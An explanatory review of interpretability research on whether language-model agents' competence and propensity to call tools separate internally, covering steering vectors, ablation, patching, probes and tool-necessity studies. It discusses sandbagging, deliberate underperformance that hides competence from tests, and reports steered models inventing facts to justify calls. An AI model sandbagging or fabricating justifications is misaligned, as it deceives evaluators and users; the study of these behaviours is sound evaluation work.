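# Do competence and propensity for agentic actions separate inside a model's representations?

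## What competence and propensity mean, and how they are looked for inside a model

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that search the web, run code, send messages or edit files. The model itself only writes text. When some of that text is formatted as a tool call, a surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model. A tool call is the standard example of an agentic action, an output that does something in an environment instead of only conveying information. Two properties of the model affect whether it attempts such an action and whether the action succeeds. Competence, or capability, is how well the model does a task when it fully tries. Propensity is how likely the model is to attempt an action in a given situation, and how much effort it puts in.

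Safety testing needs to measure both competence and propensity, because a model that could break into a server but always declines calls for different precautions from one that readily tries and fails. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the documents that recommend considering propensities. An outside observer sees only the model's behaviour, which depends on both. If a model leaves a task undone, it may have been unable to do it or may not have attempted it. Researchers therefore study the model's internal states. If they can read and change competence and propensity independently there, the two are separate. If changing one also changes the other, they are entangled. Most of the research uses open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, because anyone can download them and record or edit what happens inside them.

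### Two dispositions, possibly one basis

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning stable features of a system defined by what it would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands safely on the shelf, because it would break if struck hard enough. To measure a disposition, a tester holds the system fixed, varies some feature of the context, and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. In the paper's notation, the tester maps p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the context and θ the system's own properties.

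Competence shows in how behaviour varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum or the length of the exploit chain a cyberattack needs. Propensity shows in how behaviour varies with incentives, such as whether the prompt presents the act as justified, whether the user seems malicious, or whether there are signs of monitoring. For example, an agent's competence at booking travel shows as the itinerary gets more complicated, while its propensity to book without asking shows as the user gets more impatient.

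Voudouris and colleagues call competence and propensity conceptually independent. A model may be able to work out a synthesis route for a harmful chemical but never do so in any test that testers could ethically run. A model may also be inclined to take actions that it lacks the ability to carry out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tests for this second case by recording whether models choose high-risk tools when they lack the capability to carry out such actions unaided.

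Even if competence and propensity are defined and measured separately, the same mechanism inside a language model could produce both. Copper's electrical and thermal conductivity, for example, have different definitions and are measured with different instruments, but largely the same mobile electrons account for both. Behavioural measurement would not reveal a shared mechanism, since, as Voudouris and colleagues stress, one can measure a disposition accurately while knowing nothing about the mechanism behind it.

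An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording of the question changes. Using "try" and "attempt" in this sense does not require the model to have a will.

### An identity, and where it strains

For an action that cannot succeed unless the agent attempts it, the probability of success splits into two factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

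The share of tasks an agent attempts is a rough measure of its propensity, and the share of those attempts that succeed is a rough measure of its competence. The agent's benchmark score is the product of the two, so agents that differ in both can get the same score. For example, two hypothetical agents would both score 18% if one attempted 20% of the tasks and succeeded in 90% of its attempts, while the other attempted 90% and succeeded in 20%.

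The two agents would get the same benchmark score. But the first skipped 80 tasks and botched two, while the second botched 72. In an environment with real files and real recipients, a botched attempt can do damage that skipping the task cannot. If a new prompt got both agents to attempt every task, the first agent's score would rise to 90% and the second's to only 20%.

That forecast assumes the first agent would do as well on the tasks it passed over as on the ones it chose. If it had chosen the easy ones and would succeed on only 10% of the other 80, pushing it to attempt those too would add eight successes and bring its score to 26%, not 90%. So an agent's success rate on the tasks it happens to attempt is a poor measure of competence. A better measure is its success rate when someone makes it attempt every task. Causal inference writes this as P(success | do(attempt)), where "do" marks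 a condition that an experimenter has set and not merely observed. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) offer a formal way to estimate propensity from behaviour. They argue that existing propensity tests often make the reverse mistake, conflating propensity with capability when situations vary in difficulty.

The identity is even harder to apply to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of a skill the model has. A sandbagging model attempts the task in the sense that it calls the tools and hands in an answer, but it gets the answer wrong on purpose. For example, a third agent might hand in work on all 100 tasks, make an earnest attempt at 20 of them with a 90% success rate, and deliberately fail the other 80. It would also score 18%.

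| Invented agent | Tasks attempted | Attempted in earnest | Successes | Success rate at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Second | 90 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Third (sandbagging) | 100 | 20 | 18 | 90% |

(The last column assumes that the agents do not pick their tasks by difficulty.) Someone applying the identity to the third agent would put its propensity at 100% and its competence at 18%, and would be wrong about both. The repair is to let propensity cover effort and aim as well as the bare decision to start. Write e for the way the agent engages with a task: it may decline, make a half-hearted attempt, make a sham attempt that aims at failure, or make a full one. Then

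P(success) = Σ P(e) × P(success given e)

with the sum running over all the ways of engaging. Competence is the single term P(success given full effort). Propensity is the whole distribution P(e) in that situation, and the two-factor identity is the special case in which an agent either declines or goes all out.

Effort matters more for agents than for chatbots because a long task gives an agent many chances to stop. An agent that starts every ten-step task and has a 95% chance of continuing at each step will finish only about 60% of them, even if it never makes a mistake. Its logs would show failed attempts but no evidence that it lacked skill.

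A model that aims to miss every question on a multiple-choice test has to work out the right answers in order to avoid them, because guessing would get some right. A sandbagging model may therefore be using its competence internally without showing it in its output. This is one reason to expect that examining a model's internals can reveal things its test scores do not.

### Where to look: the residual stream

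A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, typically a few thousand. It passes these lists, or vectors, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP, which processes each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

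x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel in which each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its output back, so any component can influence any later one. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores determine whether the next token opens a tool call or starts an ordinary sentence.

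The same few thousand numbers carry both the model's information about how to do a task and whatever inclines it to do the task or not. If the two are separate, they must occupy different parts of the space those numbers define, or appear at different layers or tokens.

"Parts of that space" usually means directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis, that a model encodes the properties it tracks as lines or flat subspaces in its activations. In the classic example, from older word vectors, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the result to the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" therefore acts as a direction for "capital of". If u is a direction of length one,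 the dot product x·u measures how far an activation x lies along it.

### Reading a property

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, records the residual stream at the same layer and the same token position each time, and takes the difference in means:

r = (mean activation on set 1) − (mean activation on set 0)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used harmful and harmless instructions as the two sets. They computed a difference at every layer and every formatting token after the user's instruction. From these candidates, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts while disturbing the model's other behaviour least. To look for a propensity to use tools, one would contrast prompts after which the model calls a tool with prompts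 after which it answers in text.

The recipe captures every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If a model calls tools mostly on hard questions, a direction built from examples where it did and did not call a tool will partly represent difficulty, which belongs on the competence side. A careful design first matches the sets for difficulty, topic and length.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. In its usual linear form it computes

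P(property present) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The researcher then checks the probe on examples it has not seen. For propensity, the label might record whether the model went on to act. For competence, it might record whether the model gets the task right when made to try. The weight vector w is itself a direction, so a probe also says where in the space the property lies, though, as Ferrando and colleagues note, high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

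Cosine similarity compares two directions by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two directions equals 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. If competence and propensity separate, their directions should have a low cosine, but in thousands of dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular too.

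### Changing a property

Probes and cosine similarities measure a model's representations without changing them, so to find out what a direction does, a researcher has to alter it and observe the model's behaviour.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

A positive α moves the activations towards the property, and a negative α moves them away from it. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every token, in the layer they took it from. If the model's behaviour changes, moving the activations along the vector's direction is enough to change it.

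Ablation removes something to see what depends on it. Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length one,

x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). After ablation, every input has a value of zero along r̂, so that value no longer distinguishes one input from another. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token because a later component could otherwise write the direction back in. They also show that an edit to the model's weights has exactly the same effect, which makes the change permanent. Researchers also ablate whole components by replacing the output of an attention head or a layer with zeros or with its average.

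Patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then comes a run on the Colosseum prompt, with one chosen activation overwritten by the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. The researcher repeats this for every layer or component of interest. Because the two prompts share their language, grammar and type of question, none of those can produce the shift, whereas zeroing out the same activation could have disturbed any of them. The swap can also be confined to one direction u, leaving the rest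 of the activation alone:

x′ = x − (x·u)u + (x_source·u)u

Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. When an outcome needs both A and B, and the receiving run has neither, restoring only one does nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. When either A or B is enough, breaking only one does nothing, because the other still produces the outcome.

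A successful agentic action is close to the first kind, since it needs both the skill and the attempt. If the prompt for the receiving run is too hard for the model and also gives it a reason to hold back, patching in only the skill or only the inclination will not produce success. The prompts in a pair should therefore present the same task with and without a reason to decline, or the same incentives at two levels of difficulty. Scoring attempts and successes separately also helps, because an overall success rate would not show the effect of a patch that restored only the attempt.

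### Four tests of separation

With these methods, a claim that competence and propensity are separate can face four tests of increasing weight.

The first is that each property can be read from the activations by its own probe. This test is easy to pass if a model attempts nearly everything it can do and little else, because the labels for "able" and "will act" then almost coincide. If they agree on 95 tasks out of 100, a probe that reads only competence will score 95% as a probe for propensity. The test is informative only on tasks where the two labels differ, so the data must include tasks the model can do but declines, and tasks it attempts but fails.

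The two directions should also differ. They may point different ways at the same layer, or the model may form them at different layers or tokens. A cosine similarity close to 1 would be very strong evidence of entanglement, at least at that layer, because steering along one direction would also steer along the other. A low cosine similarity is much weaker evidence of separation, because later layers read the whole residual stream and can combine two perpendicular directions into a single decision. Pushing on either direction would then change both behaviours.

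The third test is double dissociation, in which changing either property leaves the other intact. The term comes from neuropsychology, where damage to Broca's area impairs speech production but largely spares comprehension, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse. Finding only one of the two effects would not show that there are two processes, because a single resource that drives both attempts and success could produce it. If attempts collapsed when that resource fell below 80% of normal, but success held up until 40%, mild damage would reduce attempts and leave success untouched.

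*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short argument that the full pattern rules that out. In an invented example, an agent attempts 90% of tasks and, when made to attempt them all, succeeds on 90%. One intervention cuts its attempts to 20% and leaves the success rate at 90%, while another leaves attempts at 90% and cuts the success rate to 20%. (These match the first two agents of the earlier example, but both now come from one model. On an ordinary benchmark, either intervention would lower the score from 81% to 18%.) If one process drove both measures, and neither measure ever fell as the process strengthened, the process would have to be stronger after the second intervention than after the first, because attempts are higher. It would also have to be weaker, because success is lower, which is a contradiction.

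A double dissociation supports the claim that two functions can be controlled independently. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* says that researchers usually infer relative functional independence from it, and reports extensive criticism of the further assumption that the mind consists of self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks that have no separable components. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term with varying degrees of caution. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) applies it to the value a model reports and the value it reasons with, and *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) takes a pattern of this kind as evidence of "partial functional separation". For oversight, independent control is most of what we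 would want, whether or not two distinct parts produce it.

A claim that one property stayed intact has to be quantified. A strong enough push along almost any direction will garble a model's text and ruin its performance on everything, so a fair experiment measures the effect on both properties over a range of strengths and compares it with the effect of a random direction of the same length. Competence also has to be measured with the attempt forced, for instance by writing the opening of the tool call into the model's reply, because otherwise an agent that has stopped attempting will look like one that has lost the skill.

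The last test is whether training can change one property without the other. Steering temporarily pushes a model's activations along a direction that a researcher chose, whereas training adjusts a very large number of weights to fit the training examples, and its effects persist across prompts. If competence and propensity shared most of their mechanisms, training aimed at one should also change the other. Researchers can check this with a password-locked model, which has been trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a set string. Without the string, the model has the competence but not the propensity. If a little further training makes it use the skill without the password, even on tasks far from the training examples, that training has probably changed propensity and left competence unchanged. To make this convincing, researchers need to give the same training to a model that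 never had the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training taught the task rather than only changing propensity.

The tests are ordered by how much each result should change someone's view, but passing a stronger test does not always imply passing the weaker ones. For example, training might change only propensity in a model where nobody has found a clean direction for propensity, perhaps because the model does not represent it along a single line. A model could also pass the third test for one tool and fail it for another.

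## How the decision to call a tool is represented

An agent may call a tool when it should have answered in words, pick an unsuitable tool, or pick a suitable one and fill in the wrong arguments. Calling a tool unnecessarily is a matter of propensity, and filling in the wrong arguments is a matter of competence. The choice of tool involves both, because a model may choose badly out of inclination or because it misunderstands what the tools do. Researchers have found directions in the residual stream that control whether a model calls a tool, and others that control which tool it names. They have much less evidence on whether the calls they produce by changing activations along these directions are correct, and that evidence is needed to tell whether competence and propensity separate.

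### One verb, one layer, one vector

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the decision to call a tool in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model opens each tool call with a special token. When its visible reasoning is switched off, its first token either opens a call or begins an ordinary sentence, so the researchers could study the decision as the prediction of a single token.

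An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and formatting rules, and any of them might affect that prediction. To isolate one cause, Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, such as "save" or "explore" a function in a file. The execution verbs were add, build, complete, save and write, and the analysis verbs were discuss, explore, inspect, review and study. The only available tool writes a file. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the model called the tool when given the execution verb and answered in text when given the analysis verb. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. Selecting the pairs this way guarantees a clean split between the two kinds of prompt, so the interesting results come from interfering with the mechanism.

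They first patched the residual stream from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer and one token position at a time. The position that mattered shifted in higher layers from the verb to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its response. Patching that last position at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

A full patch carries over everything that differs between two runs, so to find what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues averaged over the 300 training pairs. They computed a "tool-call vector" by subtracting the mean activation for analysis prompts from the mean for execution prompts, at layer 24 and the last prompt token. Adding this vector to the held-out analysis prompts raised the share that opened a call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the execution prompts lowered the share from 100%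 to 0%. The model's raw score for the call token averaged 25.11 on analysis prompts and 32.28 on execution prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the score by 7.39 and subtracting it lowered the score by 7.48, so using this one vector at one position changed the score about as much as changing the verb did.

A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. But in a separate control, random vectors at layer 24 induced tool calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, compared with almost none at the neighbouring layers. Some of the increase in tool calls at layer 24 may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

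### Beyond coding prompts

To test whether the vector represented only the difference between "write" and "discuss" in requests about code, Gong and colleagues tried it on web searches, SQL database queries and emails, with 100 held-out pairs for each, new tools, and new verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". Adding the vector induced a call on every no-call prompt, removing it stopped every call, and a random vector of the same length changed no decisions. They kept the direction from the coding prompts but rescaled its length for each domain, using separate examples from that domain.

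A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of long conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. At the points the researchers tested, the prompt contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. They used the original vector without rescaling it. Removing it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns the model would have answered in text. Random vectors changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

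| Test on Qwen3-8B | Calls stopped by removal | Calls induced by addition |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, SQL and email (vector rescaled) | 100% | 100% |
| τ²-Bench conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Requests without an action verb | 93.1% | not tested |

(The last row covers questions and statements that only imply a need for a tool, such as ones that begin "Is it true that".)

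The τ²-Bench figures are the best guide to how an agent would behave in use, and they show that the vector has a real but limited influence, since nearly two thirds of the calls still occurred after it was removed. The researchers also fitted vectors for six other models of 4 to 24 billion parameters, with widely varying results. Removal stopped between 61.3% and 97.0% of these models' calls, and addition induced calls on between 7.5% and 92.0% of text turns. The gap between the two effects was largest in Qwen3.5-4B, where removal stopped 88.4% of calls but addition induced them on only 7.5% of text turns. A call may need several things at once, so that supplying only one rarely starts it, which is the kind of case Heimersheim and Nanda warn about.

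### A tendency that comes from the prompt

Gong and colleagues found that most of the model's inclination to call a tool comes from the standard text around the request and is present before a verb like "write" has any effect. That text has three parts: role instructions, a description of each tool, and a format template that shows how to write a call. The researchers removed parts in turn and measured the average probability that the model would open a call, using either neutral verbs such as "consider" and "handle" or the analysis verbs.

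| Text around the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template alone | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With only the template, the model showed a propensity to call tools with no prospect of success. It opened a call almost every time, although the prompt described no tool. Adding the tool description to the template and role instructions made the model more selective, cutting its call rate on analysis requests from 0.41 to 0.004. The near-zero rates without the template are harder to interpret because the template shows the model the token that the researchers counted. Removing the template may therefore have taken away the format as well as the inclination to call a tool.

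Even with the full text in place, greetings and unrelated questions led to no calls. In a separate set of 300 tasks, a coding task with no verb led to calls 32.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% with a neutral verb and 100% with an execution verb. The verb's effect also depends on the tool available. "Review" produced calls on 4% of requests when the tool wrote files and 100% when it submitted reviews, while "write" produced calls on 100% with the file-writing tool and 34% with the review tool. So the model responds to the fit between what the user asks for and what the tool does.

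Analysis verbs lower the tendency to call a tool mainly through the MLPs in layers 20 to 23, which supplied 77.7% of the difference that builds up along the tool-call vector in those layers. Gong and colleagues examined these MLPs with transcoders, substitute networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features. Each feature is active on certain inputs and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on execution prompts, and most of the important ones wrote in the opposite direction to the tool-call vector. One of them, at layer 23, pointed towards words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing", and the training prompts that activated it most contained "discuss" and "explore". The researchers interpret this family of features as signalling that the task does not need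 a tool.

Switching off five of these features, out of 655,360, raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random features in the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five features therefore suppress calls, but removing them closed only about 9% of the gap along the vector, so the rest of the suppression must be spread over many other features.

In a broader test, the researchers replaced the full output of the MLPs in layers 20 to 23 on analysis prompts with the output from the matching execution prompts. The call rate rose to 95%. It fell to zero when they then reset only the activation's position along the tool-call vector at layer 24, which is strong evidence that these layers affect the decision through that direction. The reverse swap fits this account less well, because 93% of execution prompts still produced a call after receiving the MLP outputs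 from analysis prompts. Suppression by these four layers can prevent a call on a prompt that already discourages one, but it is seldom enough to do so on other prompts.

In all seven models, the features more active on analysis prompts contributed more than those more active on execution prompts, by factors of 1.30 to 3.26. A tool-call vector therefore largely measures how little suppression there is. Gong and colleagues compare this to the refusal direction, which also overrides a strong default. In these models, the propensity to act depends on both the model and its prompt, so a developer can change it greatly by editing the format template, without altering any weights.

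### Before the visible reasoning

Many agents run on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act. If the model decides whether to call a tool while writing that text, anyone who reads it can follow the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether the decision can already be decoded from the model's activations before it writes the first word of reasoning. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether the model would call a tool, using two benchmarks that mix requests the available tools can handle with requests they cannot.

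Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one (guessing scores 0.5). Just before the reasoning began, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by its end. The probes' early predictions matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

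A probe can predict whether a model will call a tool before the model has decided. If a user asks for music and the only tool sets an alarm, the mismatch is already in the prompt, and a probe that detects it will usually predict correctly that no call follows. In the verb experiments, a probe on Qwen3-8B could tell execution prompts from analysis prompts by layer 1, long before the layers in which Gong and colleagues found the controlling state. Early probe accuracy therefore shows only that the model has the information that will determine its decision.

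Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models. They built a vector from the activations just before the reasoning and added or subtracted it, testing each direction on 100 held-out examples. With reasoning on and at the strongest setting, steering changed the final decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. An unrelated vector for true and false statements changed none. This shows that the steering vector influences the action, but not that the state before the reasoning determines it, because the researchers kept applying the vector while the model wrote its reasoning.

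In Qwen3-4B, steering changed the decision to call a tool more often when reasoning was on. On the When2Call benchmark, the strongest steering suppressed 49% of calls and induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning on, compared with 18% and 29% with it off. When the decision flipped, the reasoning also grew longer on average, by 5% to 102% depending on the setting.

The model's reasoning changed to suit the new action. Two other language models, acting as judges, sorted the changes into categories. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. Steering away from calls mostly produced hesitation. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called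 the search tool after a few sentences. The steered model questioned whether it also needed the state, reasoned for nearly three times as long, and ended by asking the user for more information.

That last case would look like incompetence to someone who saw only the transcript. The model seems unable to work out how to fill in a simple form, although it had just done so without steering. A change in propensity can therefore look like a lack of skill, even in the model's own description of what it is doing.

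### Which tool the model picks

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the choice of tool by writing the opening of a call into the model's reply, so that the next words had to be a tool's name. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two example requests. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a direction from the first tool to the second.

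The main experiment used 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs, and tested each pair on a request not used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding 0.7 times the direction at the last layer made the model write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in 0% to 1% of pairs. Most targets did not suit the request, so these figures measure control over the tool name, not the quality of the model's choices.

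Many of the failures come from how tools are named. The edit affected only the first token of the name, and four of the tools began with "get", so steering a weather request from get_weather towards get_news only promoted a token the model would have written anyway. The researchers calculate that at most 165 of the 210 pairs could switch under these conditions, and the eight models switched on 72% to 99% of those. Tools from real software were harder to switch between, with a success rate of 31% to 53% on newly worded requests.

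Steering at the last layer may only make one word more likely, since Wu and colleagues found that writing the target tool's first token into the reply worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering direction switched more calls than a direction built only to raise the score of the target tool's name. It also kept 92% to 100% of its switches after they removed the parts that point towards the tools' names. Part of the choice of tool therefore exists before the model chooses a word.

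It is less clear whether this reflects the model's own choice or its understanding of the request. A small text encoder that saw only the request identified the correct tool about as well as the activations did. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the tool list and looked at requests for which this changed the model's answer. The request alone cannot predict such a change because it stays the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer activations at the end of the prompt matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B, the counts were 76 and 76. The evidence that the activations carry a particular model's choice, and not only the meaning of the request, is good for Gemma and weak for other models.

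Steering can change whether a model calls a tool while leaving its choice of tool mostly intact. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built a single vector for calling any of three tools. In Qwen3-4B, steering with it raised the share of questions that led to a call from 7% to 82%. The model still sent 100% of its calls on factual questions to the search tool, 99% on arithmetic to the calculator, and 90% on sorting and date puzzles to Python. The same vector also suppressed calls to six tools it was not built from, about as strongly as vectors made for each of those tools.

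The same group's *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) found less similarity between tools. Models labelled each step with a heading such as "Code", "Search" or "AskUser", and the separate vectors for these three tools had cosine similarities of only 0.32 to 0.64. Each vector contrasts one tool's heading with the "Reasoning" heading, so it would mix the decision to act with the choice of tool. The two results are compatible if the inclination to act has a part that all tools share and a part specific to each.

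### Whether the induced calls are any good

Gong and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's first token opened a call, and they state that they did not evaluate the choice of tool, the arguments or the outcome of the task. Their 100% success rate therefore shows control over propensity but leaves open whether steering keeps competence intact. A direct test would force the call with and without steering and compare how often the task succeeds.

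Other experiments let the model finish the call. Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with their single call-rate vector and found that its calls stayed well formed until the steering strength reached three times the vector's length, when calls in one of three settings began to come out malformed. Strongly steered Gemma and gpt-oss models sometimes named tools that did not exist. In the tool-switching experiments, Wu and colleagues saw some models adapt the arguments to the new tool. These models did much the same when the researchers gave them the tool's name directly, which suggests that ordinary text generation fills in the arguments once the name is present, regardless of how it was produced.

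A well-formed call can still be useless. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. The unsteered model explains that it cannot play music, while the steered model sets the volume to 100. That call would pass a format check because the tool exists and the argument is valid.

The best evidence that induced calls help comes from live web searches. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on factual questions about obscure subjects. Steering raised its searches from almost none to about 1.1 per question and its accuracy from 29% to 56%, so the model could already search at least well enough to benefit. However, the questions came from the least-known tenth of their source, where nearly any extra search has a chance of helping. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) steers more selectively, using a probe to decide whether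 to push the model towards a call or away from one. In the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised a score that balances missed calls against unwanted ones from 0.18 to 0.50, and cut the false-alarm rate from 0.15 to 0.05.

The heading experiments suggest the opposite. In five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues removed the direction that held back tool use. Every model then made more calls in every domain, and its scores fell. On questions that need up-to-date information, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.05 to 3.87 calls per question while its accuracy dropped from 56% to 44%. The evidence is stronger on tasks that required asking the user for missing details. Llama-3.1-8B's calls rose from 3.77 to 4.20 per task, yet its main score for recovering those details fell from 54.8 to 15.5. The other four models also made more calls and recovered less. If the edit had changed only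 how often the models acted, more questions should have turned up at least as many details. The edit either made the questions worse or led the models to repeat themselves, so it did not change propensity alone.

Part of the disagreement may come from the type of edit, since ablation, unlike steering, erases the differences between requests along the chosen direction. For example, Chen and colleagues ablated their call-rate vector in Gemma-4-E4B, a model that calls tools readily. Its search rate rose from 95% to 99% on questions about obscure subjects, and from 69% to 97% on questions about well-known ones. The direction that sets how readily this model acts therefore also carries some of its information about when acting is worthwhile.

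## Whether a model's sense of what it can do guides what it does

An agent that uses tools well calls one when it cannot do a task alone and answers directly otherwise. It therefore needs an internal estimate of its competence, and that estimate has to affect its propensity to call tools. The estimate is distinct from the competence, since a model may be able to multiply two large numbers even if nothing in its activations indicates that it can. Researchers can predict a model's success from its activations fairly well, but the same models' tool calls match that information only loosely.

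### Need, measured by the model's own failures

A small model may need a calculator for a sum that a larger model gets right unaided, but earlier tests of tool use mostly gave each question one label for all models. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) labelled each question separately for each model. They ran each model ten times on each question without tools, with some randomness in sampling, and counted a tool as needed if the model got the answer wrong even once.

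The label reflects the model's own competence, and it is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). "Needed" therefore means that the model is unreliable on the question, though it may well answer correctly on any one attempt. Increasing the number of runs from five to fifteen raised the share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%, averaged over the models.

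Cheng and colleagues tested two Qwen and two Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, from "21 + 59" to chains of 39 terms, and on the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. They counted a mismatch when the model failed to make a call it needed or made one it didn't need. Mismatches occurred on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

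Their counts also show how far need affects the call rate, and how each model would have fared if it had never called a tool:

| Model and task | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch with no calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
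| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so propensity responds to competence, or to something correlated with it. But the response is weak, since in seven rows never calling a tool would have matched the model's needs better than the calls it made. A general eagerness or reluctance to call tools doesn't explain the errors, because Qwen3-8B called too often on arithmetic and too rarely on factual questions.

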